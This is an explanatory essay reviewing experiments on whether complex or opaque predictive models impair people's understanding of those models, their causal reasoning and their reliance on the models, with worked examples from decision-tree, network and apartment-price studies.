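# Do complex, hard-to-understand AI models lead people to reason worse about cause and effect in their predictions?

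## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

A predictive model is a rule for turning known facts about a new case into a guess about something unknown. A computer usually fits the rule to records of past cases. Banks use such models to guess who will repay a loan, and American courts use them to guess which released prisoners the police will arrest again. Researchers call each known fact, such as a person's age or the floor area of a flat, a feature. A person usually then has to decide what to do with the prediction. Some models are short enough to write on an index card, while others perform millions of multiplications for a single prediction, and nobody, including the people who built them, can follow how the input became the output.

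A common worry is that people who work with the complicated models reason worse as a result. Spelled out, the worry has four steps:

1. The more complex a model is, the less people understand it.
2. People who understand a model poorly reason badly about what causes its predictions.
3. Because they reason badly about causes, they follow the model uncritically.
4. Interpretable models, which people can follow from input to output, cure this, so people should prefer them where the stakes are high.

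A typical version of the claim comes from medicine. *Beyond Black-Box AI* (2025), a paper on dementia care, argues that complex models often give no reasoning a person can understand, and that clinicians lose the insight into disease they got from the coefficients of older statistical models. It warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust an algorithm's output without clinical reasoning, and calls for systems that go beyond black boxes.

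Any of the steps could be false even if those next to it are true. If people in an experiment made more mistakes working out what a large model will predict than what a small one will, that would support step 1 but leave the other three untested. One weakness of step 3 is that people who cannot make sense of a model may either defer to it or ignore it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure the use of AI advice, lists both automation bias and aversion to algorithms among the known patterns. Step 4 could fail even if the first three hold, for instance if a readable model gave people unwarranted confidence.

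A test of the whole chain would vary a model's complexity, measure understanding, causal judgement and reliance in the same people, and check whether reliance rose *because* causal judgement got worse. Without such a test, we have to combine results from different people doing different tasks, and "understanding" may not mean the same thing in each experiment.

### Models people can follow, and models they cannot

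*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) reproduces a small points-based model for predicting a new conviction within two years of release from prison. Two or more earlier arrests add a point, and five or more add another. An earlier arrest for breaking a local ordinance adds one, as does being 18 to 24 at release. Being 40 or over subtracts one. A last step converts the score into a probability. A 22-year-old with three earlier arrests, none under a local ordinance, scores 2. Anyone can check that sum and see that the same person would have scored 1 at age 30, and that the seriousness of the latest crime does not affect the score.

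Another common kind of interpretable model is the decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) calls a model simulatable if a person can reasonably inspect all of it at once and calculate its output for a given input.

A model's size affects how hard it is to understand at least as much as its type does. A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which takes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer below and puts them through a simple fixed function. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) pointed out that a deep enough tree or a long enough list of rules could be harder to follow than a compact network, although people usually treat networks as the standard example of a hard-to-understand model. He also denied that trees, rule lists or linear models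 (weighted sums of the features) are interpretable by nature. So an experiment that compares "trees" with "networks" compares particular trees with particular networks, and researchers need to report their sizes.

An opaque model, or black box, is one whose path from input to prediction a person cannot follow. There are two quite different ways to get one, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin explains: the function may be too complicated for any human to comprehend, or it may be proprietary. With a complicated model that is open to inspection, Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, notes that people at least know which variables go in and what form the model has, and can try to take it apart. With a simple model that a company keeps secret, outsiders may not even be able to feed it test cases. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial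 score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, which she has evidence is hidden and not especially complicated. (The two can also come together, since a very simple secret formula is easy to reverse-engineer and its owner has a reason to complicate it.)

This matters for step 1, which is about complexity. An experiment that shows one group a short formula and hides it from another tests the effect of hiding. It does not show what happens when a model is fully visible but too big to understand. Opacity also depends on the audience. Under the definition in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), developers, doctors and patients can each find the same model opaque for a different reason.

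A third option, besides using a simple model or accepting an opaque one, is to keep the opaque model and add a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of a prediction that a separate method produces afterward. Two kinds are common. A feature attribution assigns each feature a share of the credit for the prediction. The widely used method LIME, for example, generates many slight variations on the case, records the opaque model's prediction for each, and fits a short weighted sum to the results, with the weights serving as the explanation. A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the output. In Rudin's example, a borrower who was refused a loan learns that they would have received it with $5,000 less debt and 50% more savings. Such a change is sufficient but not necessary, since a better-paid job might also have led to approval.

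Rudin argues that every post-hoc explanation is wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model perfectly would be the model itself. An explanation that agrees with the model nine times in ten therefore misleads the reader the tenth time. This is part of her case for using interpretable models when the stakes are high. Whether or not she is right, evidence that post-hoc explanations help or fail to help people does not show whether interpretable models help them.

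### What moves the forecast and what moves the weather

A barometer's needle responds to air pressure, and low pressure also brings storms, so the needle's position is a good predictor of them. A model could therefore forecast the weather from the needle's position alone. If somebody opened the case and pushed the needle down, the forecast would change to a storm, but the weather would stay the same.

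A barometer's needle causes the forecast but has no effect on the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses the barometer, a stock example in philosophy, in discussing the idea that a cause is something one can manipulate to change its effect. To test whether the needle affects the weather, an experimenter has to set it using something unconnected with the air pressure, such as the output of a randomising device. If the experimenter checks the pressure and sets the needle to match, the needle's position will still correlate with storms, and the trial won't show whether it causes them.

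*Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020) applies this test to models, under which a factor helps to explain an output if intervening on it changes the output. Causal reasoning about a model means judging which inputs or steps produce its output, while causal reasoning about the world means judging which real factors produce the outcome the model predicts. A person can do one well and the other badly. For example, someone might correctly understand that a forecasting model relies on a barometer's needle, but wrongly believe that moving the needle would bring rain.

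The two differ because most predictive models are fitted to predict accurately, and any reliable association helps with that. Many associations come from confounding, where two things are linked because a third factor affects both or because one of them changes how people are treated. Air pressure, for example, affects both the needle and the storm. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) gives a similar case, in which wet ground today helps a model predict tomorrow's weather only because today's weather, which the model lacks, affects both. Differences in treatment can also create a link. If a school gives intensive tuition to every pupil with a poor entrance score, and the tuition works well enough, poor scores will predict good results. A head teacher who thought the poor scores were the cause might then cancel the tuition.

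Confounding remains even when a model is easy to read and its weights are visible. Lipton observes that in a simple weighted sum that predicts flu, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the other features include signs of old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

Professionals also mix up the two kinds of reasoning. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) collects statements from published applied papers that no standard attribution method supports without strong extra assumptions. One, a mistake about the model, is that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution. Another, a mistake about the world, is that one feature is more important than another "for the underlying phenomenon". Afroogh and colleagues add that "age matters a great deal" could be true of a loan model but false of borrowers. The model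 may rely on age, even though age has no relation to default, because age helps it correct other features that are related to default.

Credit scoring shows why the distinction matters in practice. Lipton notes that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for a higher credit limit and spending no more than before. This raises their score and may help them get a loan, but it doesn't change their ability to repay. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that counterfactual explanations rest on correlations in the training data and can lead people to make changes that have no effect on the real outcome.

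Step 2 of the claim now seems to be two claims, one about the model and one about the world. The first is nearly true by definition, because understanding a model largely means knowing what would change its output. The second is substantial and much less obvious, since someone could fully understand the barometer model without learning what causes storms. Step 4 has the same problem. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) states that no matter how transparent a model's decisions are, their interpretability does not imply causal understanding, which needs its own causal framework.

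### Measuring understanding

Nobody can observe understanding directly. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, likewise treat interpretability as a hidden property that experimenters can study only by changing the model or its presentation and observing what people can then do.

In forward simulation, a person gets an input and works out what the model will predict. In the what-if task, the person already knows the model's prediction for one input and works out how it would change if the input changed. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, explain the use of both with the example of a defence attorney whose client has received a risk score. The attorney may want to check that the score was calculated correctly, which is forward simulation, and to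 argue about how much it would change if a fact about the client were slightly different, which is the what-if task.

The what-if task comes closer than forward simulation to testing causal reasoning about the model, because a person with a calculator can get every forward-simulation answer right without knowing which feature mattered. Neither task tests causal reasoning about the world.

Both are easy to test badly. If a model is usually right, a participant who knows the subject can predict its output by working out the correct answer, without considering the model. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) therefore recommend balancing test cases the model gets right with ones it gets wrong. They also test participants on different cases from the ones they saw explained, since many explanations give away the answer.

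Error detection is the ability to notice and correct for a model's serious mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measure it by how far a person's estimate departs from a badly wrong prediction. This draws on knowledge of both the model and the world, because a person needs some idea of what the right answer would look like.

### When following a model is a mistake

Reliance is how far a person's final decision follows the model's advice. It is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, and Raees and Papangelis mention people who have to rely on a system even though they do not trust it highly. Over-reliance is following the advice when it is wrong. Some researchers define it more narrowly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only people who had the right answer and switched after seeing wrong advice. This excludes people who had already made the same mistake as the model, because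 the advice may not be why they agree with it. To use this definition, an experimenter has to record each person's decision before showing them the advice.

High reliance is no fault in itself. Take a yes-or-no task where the model is right in a share *a* of cases, and a person who follows it with probability *r* whether it is right or wrong, so with no discernment at all. This person decides correctly by following right advice or refusing wrong advice, and the share of correct decisions is

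*ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) = (1 − *a*) + *r*(2*a* − 1).

If the model is right more than half the time, the share of correct decisions rises with *r*, the share of cases in which someone follows the model. With a model that is right 75% of the time, someone who follows it in 60% of cases decides correctly 55% of the time. Following it in 80% of cases raises that to 65%, and always following it raises it to 75%. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) likewise notes that, with an AI of that accuracy, people who follow the advice more often will make more correct decisions without getting any better at telling good advice from bad.

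Discernment can be measured as the difference between how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. The second rate alone can make people look more discerning than they are, because someone who rejects everything the model produces never over-relies on it. The formal definition in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the loss from following a model too much or too little from the loss from failing to tell cases apart.

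Grading each decision by its outcome is unfair to people because it blames them for errors they could not have foreseen. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) proposes grading the strategy instead. Under this proposal, deferring to the model is appropriate when the person can expect it to do better than they would, even if it turns out to be wrong in that case. By that standard, a fair amount of what outcome grading counts as over-reliance is sensible.

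Step 3 is best tested on cases where the model is wrong and the person had some usable sign of it, such as an odd input or a relevant fact that the model leaves out. For example, a judge who can read the points score knows that it leaves out how serious the latest crime was, and so knows at least one situation in which to depart from it. If the claim is right, people with a readable model should depart from it in such cases more often than people with an opaque one, and should still follow it in other cases.

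## Running a decision tree, a regression and a neural network by hand

Step 1 of the claim, that people understand complex models less well, is the easiest to test, because an experimenter can put a whole model on a page and ask people to run it by hand. Slack and colleagues did this with 1,000 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant got a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, in random order. A logistic regression adds up the features, each multiplied by a weight, and uses a fixed curve to convert the sum into a number between 0 and 1. In this study, 0.5 or more counted as a yes.

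For each model, participants did forward simulation first and then a what-if task, in which the researchers changed one feature by a small amount.

The features had no meaning, so nobody could guess a model's output from knowledge of the subject. The researchers generated random points with two, four or eight coordinates and labelled each point yes or no according to whether one particular coordinate was negative. In three of their four datasets they also rotated the points, so that the right answer depended on all the coordinates. They chose the questions so that half the answers were yes and the small change in the what-if task flipped the answer half the time. Guessing would therefore score 50% on either task, as would giving the same answer twice on the what-if task.

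The analysis covers the 930 people who said they had done their best and who passed a simple addition question. This is how many of them answered correctly:

| Model | Forward simulation | What-if task | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

Most researchers would have predicted this order. But although they usually class logistic regression with trees as interpretable, its results in forward simulation were closer to the network's. Participants gave 125 fewer right answers with the regression than with the tree, and only 36 more than with the network, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Slack and colleagues suggest that this may be because the regression and the network looked so alike on the page. Both were arithmetic worksheets,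 while the tree was a flow chart.

On the what-if task, people did better with the regression than with the network. They gave 499 right answers with the network, which the researchers could not distinguish from guessing. Because the researchers considered 28 statistical tests, they multiplied every p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if everyone had guessed) by 28, which gave 0.78 for this result. Without the correction it would be about 0.03. People using the network probably did slightly better than guessing, but not by enough to be of much use.

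### One network question, worked through

Slack and colleagues print one of the network questions in full. The inputs are *a* = −85 and *b* = −17. Each unit adds a constant to the weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. The first layer has three units:

- *f*: (−2.42 × −85) + (0 × −17) + 0.84 = 206.54, so *f* = 206.54
- *g*: (−0.21 × −85) + (0.05 × −17) − 0.58 = 16.42, so *g* = 16.42
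- *h*: (1.32 × −85) + (0.06 × −17) + 0.31 = −112.91, so *h* = 0

These three numbers are the inputs to the next layer:

- *j*: 0*f* + 0*g* + 0*h* − 0.83 = −0.83, so *j* = 0
- *k*: −1.02*f* − 0.89*g* + 0.81*h* + 4.09 = −221.19, so *k* = 0
- *l*: −0.39*f* − 0.23*g* + 0.31*h* − 0.73 = −85.06, so *l* = 0

The last step is 0*j* + 2*k* + 0.57*l* − 4.78, which comes to −4.78. The curve converts that to about 0.01, so the answer is no. (The paper describes its network as having one hidden layer, meaning a layer between input and output, but this question has two.)

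Now *a* changes to −89. Redoing all 18 multiplications would work, but it is much quicker to notice that every unit in the second layer outputs zero, so the answer comes entirely from the constant −4.78. It could become a yes only if *k* or *l* rose above zero, and their totals are 221 and 85 below zero. After the change, *f* and *g*, which both lower *k* and *l*, rise to 216.22 and 17.26, while *h* stays at zero. The totals for *k* and *l* therefore fall further, to about −232 and −89, so all three second-layer units still output zero and the final sum is still exactly −4.78.

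Noticing this is causal reasoning about the model, and someone who correctly filled in every box in the forward task might still miss it. They could answer "no" again and be right, but always answering "no" would score only 50% across all the questions.

With a regression, a person can always use the same shortcut of multiplying the change by that feature's weight, adding the result to the old total, and checking whether the sign is different. In a network, the effect of a change depends on which units are at zero, which varies from one input to the next.

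This network has also learned a much simpler rule than its calculation suggests. With *b* at −17, the printed weights give a no for every negative whole number *a* and a yes from zero upward. The arithmetic therefore only checks whether *a* is negative, which is how the researchers labelled their points. Anyone who realised this could answer every such question at a glance, but the worksheet gives no hint of it.

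### Arithmetic, layout and luck

Of the people who gave the right output for the tree, 83% also got its what-if question right, compared with 72% for the regression and 61% for the network. The network's low score might mostly come from people who never got through the arithmetic, rather than from people who ran the network without knowing what would change its output. The answers were yes or no, so many of the 556 people who were right about the network's output were lucky. If everyone who couldn't run it guessed at random, about as many of them would have been right as wrong. Since 374 people were wrong, about 374 of the 556 would have guessed correctly, leaving fewer than 200 who really ran the network.

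The layout of the questions may have made the what-if task harder for the regression and the network. People with the tree still had the whole flow chart and could trace a new path through it. For the other two models, the page showed the figures people had entered before, including any mistakes, but gave them no blanks for a new calculation. This matters little for a regression, where one multiplication is enough, but a lot for a network. Between the forward task and the what-if task, the number of right answers rose by 2 for the tree and fell by 13 for the regression and 57 for the network. These scores fit the layout explanation, but they also fit the explanation that changes to a network are harder to reason about. Rerunning the study with fresh blanks for everybody would help separate the two. Slack and colleagues caution that their results apply to the models together with the way they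 drew them.

### Counting operations

To compare different types of model on one scale, the researchers counted the operations, including arithmetic and logical ones, that a computer performs when it runs a model on a particular input. At each branching point of a tree, the computer looks up a value, checks whether the path has ended, and makes a comparison. In Slack and colleagues' example, one input reaches its answer at a depth of five and takes 17 operations, while another reaches a depth of ten in the same tree and takes 32. This measure of complexity therefore depends on the input as well as the model, so a tree could be easy to follow for one defendant and hard for another.

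People took longer as the number of operations rose, for all three types of model, but their accuracy clearly fell only for trees. The regressions and networks each covered a narrower range of operation counts, which may be why they showed no trend. Their ranges also didn't overlap, so we can't tell whether the networks were harder because they needed more operations or because they were networks. The experiment's best evidence that complexity itself causes mistakes, with the type of model held constant, therefore comes from trees, which people generally regard as the most readable type. This supports Lipton's point about deep trees.

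All of these models were toys. A determined person can work through a network with six hidden units in a few minutes, so it isn't really opaque in the sense used here. People who use networks of realistic size don't run them by hand. They watch what the model does and form expectations, so the trend in these results doesn't show that they would be helpless. Hase and Bansal measured how well this works before they showed their participants any explanations. Students with some training in computing or statistics looked at 16 examples of a network's predictions, about either film reviews or people's incomes, and then predicted its output for new cases. They were right 69.7% of the time in forward simulation and 63.1% on what-if questions, a difference within the margin of error. Both scores are higher than those for the toy network, but the comparison is loose because the participants were different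 and the subject was familiar.

Popowski (2026) goes further in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, arguing that complexity often isn't what stops people from predicting what an algorithm will do. Participants predicted an algorithm's behaviour with 85% accuracy when it relied on a concept that they already had, that formed a single idea, and that they applied much as the algorithm did. For other algorithms, accuracy was 54%. Step 1 therefore looks solid if understanding a model means being able to carry out its calculation, but much weaker if it means knowing what to expect from the model.

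Neither kind of understanding guarantees good decisions. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) treats forward simulation as a minimal requirement and notes that people who succeed at it do not necessarily perform well when working with an AI. Participants in these experiments did not have to use a model's advice, unlike those in the apartment-price experiments.

### Longer rules and new concepts

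Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, studied decision sets, which are collections of separate if-then rules, and varied their complexity in controlled ways. The rules described the food preferences of imaginary aliens or, in a version with the same logic, the medicines that would treat the aliens' symptoms. One example in the team's technical report, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), is a rule to recommend dairy or vegetables if the alien is calm, or if it is grumpy and the weather is rainy.

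The researchers varied the number of rules (2, 5 or 10), the number of items each rule recommended, the number of new concepts the set introduced, and how often the same condition appeared in different rules. A concept was a combination of conditions that other rules then used. Participants did forward simulation, checked whether a suggested meal or medicine fitted the rules (verification), and judged whether replacing one observation would change that answer (a what-if task).

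Each new concept slowed people down most, by about six seconds a question. An extra rule added about one second, and an extra item in the recommendations about two. The effect of size was statistically clear in only one of the two versions, which is the recipes according to the paper's text but the medicines according to the p-values in its table. Repeated conditions made no clear difference. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when a concept was written out in full inside the rule than when it was named and defined separately. The researchers had expected separate definitions to help, as they do in ordinary writing.

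Mistakes depended on the type of task, and none of these kinds of complexity reliably caused them. In the two experiments on size, the odds of a right answer on a what-if question were at most about a quarter of the odds in forward simulation. They were also lower in the other four experiments, although in one of those the difference could have been chance. What-if questions generally took the longest too. Lage and colleagues think that people first simulated the model and then did the extra reasoning.

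Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy ahead of speed, so those who found a set of rules difficult could take longer over it. This may explain why their result seems to conflict with the finding that people made more mistakes on deeper trees. In pilot studies with time limits, accuracy dropped sharply. Lage and colleagues also excluded anyone who failed the practice questions, so the remaining participants were good at this sort of puzzle. That left 367 of the 900 people they recruited (41%), whereas the 2019 experiment with trees and networks kept 93%. A busy official with two minutes per case could well make mistakes where these participants took longer.

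### Weights and rules as explanations of a network

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) used models that people can't run by hand. They trained neural networks to classify wines by quality and mushrooms by edibility, using six features, and replaced the labels with "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that prior knowledge would help less. Participants saw a simpler model that imitated the network, rather than the network's own workings. The simpler model was either a set of weights to multiply and add, a small decision tree, or sometimes one and sometimes the other. These post-hoc explanations agreed with the network on 90% of the cases in the experiment.

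The 340 participants did 40 forward-simulation trials and then 40 what-if trials. They could see the explanation in half of the trials and relied on memory in the rest. In forward simulation, people who could see the tree were right 79% of the time for mushrooms and 75% for wine, and both figures fell to 64% when they had to remember it. People who had learned the weights did about as well from memory as when they could see them. The what-if scores were much lower. For wine, they were 44% with weights and 27% with rules.

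Adding a level to the tree, or going from three weights to six, had no significant effect on either task. This agrees with the decision-set experiments, in which modest increases in size didn't cause errors. The result has a similar weakness, since the researchers had already excluded 300 people who failed a comprehension test. Neither weights nor rules were consistently better. Rules did better than weights for mushrooms in forward simulation when participants could see them, and weights did better than rules for wine from memory. The tree did much better than the regression in the 2019 experiment, but participants there had to do exact arithmetic, whereas here they could make a rough judgement from bars showing which values were high or low.

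The new study is most useful for what it shows about how people reason. In preparatory sessions, Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 students to think aloud. In what-if trials, some students worked backward from the weights to the change they needed, and some moved a value across a threshold in the tree. Others repeated a change from an earlier trial, whether or not it suited the new case. The researchers then built CoXAM, a computer simulation of the participants, and fitted it to each person's answers. The results suggest that people who had the rules repeated an earlier change in about 43% of what-if trials, and that this was the least accurate method. Participants got no feedback in those trials, so they couldn't tell that it was failing.

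The study's conclusion that what-if questions are inherently harder than forward ones seems too strong, because people did equally well on both with the 2019 trees. The what-if tasks were also quite different. In the older experiments, the researcher made a change and participants predicted its effect, so they had a 50% chance of guessing correctly. In the new one, participants had to find a change that would flip the output, altering a single feature as little as possible. A score of 44% on that task can't be compared directly with 75% on a yes-or-no question. The what-if trials also always came second, when people may have been tired.

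The scoring matters even more, because a what-if answer counted as right only if it flipped the network's output, while people were reasoning from the imitation. When CoXAM's simulated participants had the wine tree in view and moved a feature across one of its thresholds, they flipped the tree's output 61% of the time and the network's only 33%. The 90% agreement applied to the original cases. A participant who changes a value just enough to cross a threshold ends up close to the point where the imitation switches answers, and the network may switch somewhere else. Much of what looks like bad causal reasoning about the network was therefore sound reasoning about the tree. A loan applicant who correctly used an explanation like this to find the smallest change needed for approval could still be refused.

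## Predicting apartment prices with a visible or a hidden model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate what New York apartments had sold for, with a model's prediction on the screen to help them. They measured how well people could anticipate the model's predictions, how closely people followed them, and whether people caught the model's worst mistakes. They ran four experiments with 3,800 participants in all, and preregistered each one by recording their hypotheses before running it. The participants were members of the public who did small paid tasks on the website Amazon Mechanical Turk. They earned a flat fee of $1 to $2.50, regardless of accuracy.

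### One set of predictions, four ways of showing the model

The apartments were on Manhattan's Upper West Side, and nearly all were real ones sold between 2013 and 2015. Participants saw eight features of each apartment: the number of bedrooms, bathrooms and total rooms, the floor area, the days on the market, the maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. The researchers randomly gave people either a model that used only bathrooms and floor area or one that used all eight features. They also randomly chose who would see the model's weights, which are the dollar amounts by which it multiplied each feature. The others with a model saw only which features it used, and a fifth group had no model.

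Both models were linear regressions, which add up the weighted features. The researchers fitted the two-feature model first, then kept its weights for bathrooms and floor area when they added the other six features. For the main comparisons, they picked apartments that both models priced the same to the nearest $100,000 and showed participants only the rounded price. Otherwise, people might have followed one model more closely because its prices were more accurate or looked more sensible. Since the predictions were identical, any difference in behaviour has to come from how the researchers presented the model.

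The design also varies size and visibility separately, so one group had the larger model with every weight in view.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments. Those with a model saw its prediction, gave their own estimate and then learned the real price. They then priced twelve new apartments without feedback. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict (forward simulation), saw its prediction and then estimated the sale price themselves. The first ten apartments were ordinary, and the last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms.

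### Three bathrooms and one bedroom

The two-feature model's formula is

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

The last apartment, number 12, has one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula gives $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, which participants saw as $1.5 million. With one bathroom, the same apartment would be priced at $816,000. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the apartment's size or how many bathrooms it already has. This usually causes little error, because apartments with several bathrooms tend to be large. Among the ordinary apartments in the experiment, every one with two bathrooms had at least 1,140 square feet.

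Apartment 12 has no sale price because the researchers made it up, but $1.5 million looks far too high. Their materials include four real one-bedroom apartments of 750 to 925 square feet, which sold for between $649,000 and $1.17 million. The cheapest, apartment 11, had two bathrooms in 750 square feet. The two-feature formula predicted a price of $1.19 million for it, 83% above its sale price.

### Anticipating the model and following it

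These are the average results for the ten ordinary apartments in the first experiment:

| Model | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance between own estimate and the model's | Error of own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, weights visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, weights visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
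| Eight features, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

As the researchers had predicted, people were best at anticipating the two-feature model with visible weights. That supports step 1, the link between complexity and poor understanding, since going from two visible weights to eight roughly doubled the error. But people who saw eight weights did worse than people who saw none, even though they could have calculated the model's prediction exactly. Few can have done so, because even with two features the average miss was $132,000, and anyone who worked through the formula would have landed within $50,000 of the displayed price. Seeing a longer formula doesn't seem to help people who estimate by eye anticipate the model's prediction, and may hinder them.

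The researchers also expected people to follow the visible two-feature model more closely than the hidden eight-feature one, but found no such difference ($155,000 against $151,000). People with any of the models were much more accurate than people without one, but they would have done even better by copying the model, whose average error on these apartments was under $180,000.

People's stated confidence in the model was a poor guide to how closely they followed it. In the first experiment, people with the visible two-feature model were slightly more confident in its predictions than those with the hidden eight-feature model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they followed it no more closely. The difference in confidence did not reappear in the second experiment.

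### The mistakes that visible weights made harder to catch

For the two odd apartments, the researchers preregistered only that the groups would differ, although they privately expected visible weights to help. On apartment 12, seeing the weights made estimates worse. People who could see the two-feature formula estimated $1.48 million on average, almost exactly the model's price, while the averages in the other three groups ranged from $1.25 million to $1.38 million. Across both model sizes, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the model's bad prediction than people who didn't (p = 0.003).

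The result for apartment 11 is less clear. People with visible and hidden weights were about equally far from the model's price, but those with visible weights were further from the real one. Both can be true because the model's price was too high, so a guess above it was further from the real price than a guess equally far below it. People without any model did best on this apartment.

Apartment 12 comes close to the fair test of step 3 described earlier, because the two-feature model ignores bedrooms and everyone could see that the apartment had only one. Decision researchers call this the broken-leg problem, after an anecdote about a model that is very good at predicting whether people will go to the movies that week. Anyone who knows that a particular person has a broken leg should ignore the model's prediction for that person. The people who could best anticipate the apartment model's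 predictions were the least ready to overrule it, which is the opposite of what we would expect if poor understanding made people follow a model uncritically.

New York prices are unusual, and participants from elsewhere may not have known what was plausible. So the second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and divided the prices by ten to bring them near the American median. The researchers also preregistered the direction of the effect, predicting that visible weights would make errors harder to correct. The results for apartment 12 matched this prediction. The model's price was now $150,000, people with the visible two-feature formula averaged $146,000, and the other groups averaged between $122,000 and $136,000. The experiment also replicated the earlier results for anticipating and following the model.

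The evidence on errors is narrow, despite the many participants. Every odd apartment has too many bathrooms, and the model overprices all of them. Nobody tested whether seeing the model's weights also makes it harder for people to notice other kinds of errors, such as a price that is too low.

### Estimating first

The third experiment was meant to separate people who moved toward the model's price from people who had started near it. The researchers therefore asked 1,000 new people to estimate the price of all twelve apartments before they learned that there was a model. Participants then saw the model, went through the apartments again with its predictions, and revised their estimates. Weight of advice is the share of the gap that a person closes:

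weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of 0.5. Adopting the model's price gives a weight of 1.

The average was 0.64 for the visible two-feature model and 0.60 for the hidden eight-feature model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had preregistered this comparison, and the result agrees with the first two experiments. A fifth group saw the hidden eight-feature model's predictions labeled "Human Expert" and followed them about as closely as others followed the model.

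However, the claim that visible weights make no difference to how closely people follow a model depends on comparing only those two groups. In the statistical appendix to an earlier version of their paper, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also compare everyone who saw weights with everyone who had a model with hidden weights. In the third experiment, visible weights moved people further toward the model (p = 0.001). In the first, they left people slightly further from it on ordinary apartments (p = 0.016). These results point in opposite directions, and neither comparison was among the preregistered hypotheses, so they don't establish a consistent effect. But the effect may depend on whether people have already committed to their own estimate.

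The harm on the odd apartments did not appear in this experiment. People who could see the model's weights corrected the price of apartment 12 about as much as people who could not (p = 0.85).

### A warning about the odd apartments

The researchers proposed a two-part explanation for the difference between the third experiment and the first two. One part is information overload. A display full of numbers may distract people from the apartment, so they don't notice its strange layout. In the third experiment, participants had already studied each apartment before the numbers appeared.

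The other part is anchoring, people's tendency to keep their estimates near a figure they have just seen. In the first two experiments, people's guesses about the model's price were still on the screen when they gave their own estimates. Those who could see the two-feature formula had correctly guessed that the model's price would be high. Those who couldn't see the weights had guessed lower, apparently because they wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, and this gave them a better anchor. In the third experiment, the figure on the screen was the person's own first estimate, which the model could not have influenced.

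To separate the two, the fourth experiment left out the step in which people guessed the model's prediction. It had 800 participants and used only the two-feature model. Apartment 12 returned, along with an even stranger invention that had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Half of the participants saw a red message above each of these two, which pointed out the "unusual combination" of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account. The average estimates were:

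| Apartment | Model's price | Message | Weights visible | Weights hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | $1.5 million | No | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
| 726 square feet | $1.5 million | Yes | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet | $1.1 million | No | $1.03 million | $0.92 million |
| 350 square feet | $1.1 million | Yes | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the message, people who saw the model's weights again stayed closer to its bad prediction, by about $110,000 on each apartment. Nobody had made a guess at the model's price beforehand, so anchoring on such a guess can't fully explain the effect.

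With the warning, the gap disappeared for the larger apartment. For the smaller one, a difference of about $50,000 remained. This could be due to chance (p = 0.10), so the warning reduced the harm there but may not have removed it. Even people who got the warning priced the larger apartment above all four comparable one-bedroom apartments.

Putting this remedy into practice requires a way to tell which cases are odd. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to flag them. They also suggest asking people for their own estimate first and showing the weights only on request. A flagging model could work well for strange combinations of recorded features, but only a person could catch a fact missing from the records, such as a leaking roof.

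### Too much to look at, or a convincing sum?

Analyses that the researchers did after seeing the data give some support to the overload account. In the first two experiments, the people who saw the most information, eight visible weights, were the worst at anticipating the model's predictions. They also followed the model least on ordinary apartments, where following it would have helped, and made the least accurate estimates. The loss of accuracy was small, though. In the first experiment, the largest gap between any two groups with a model was about $16,000, or roughly 1% of the average price.

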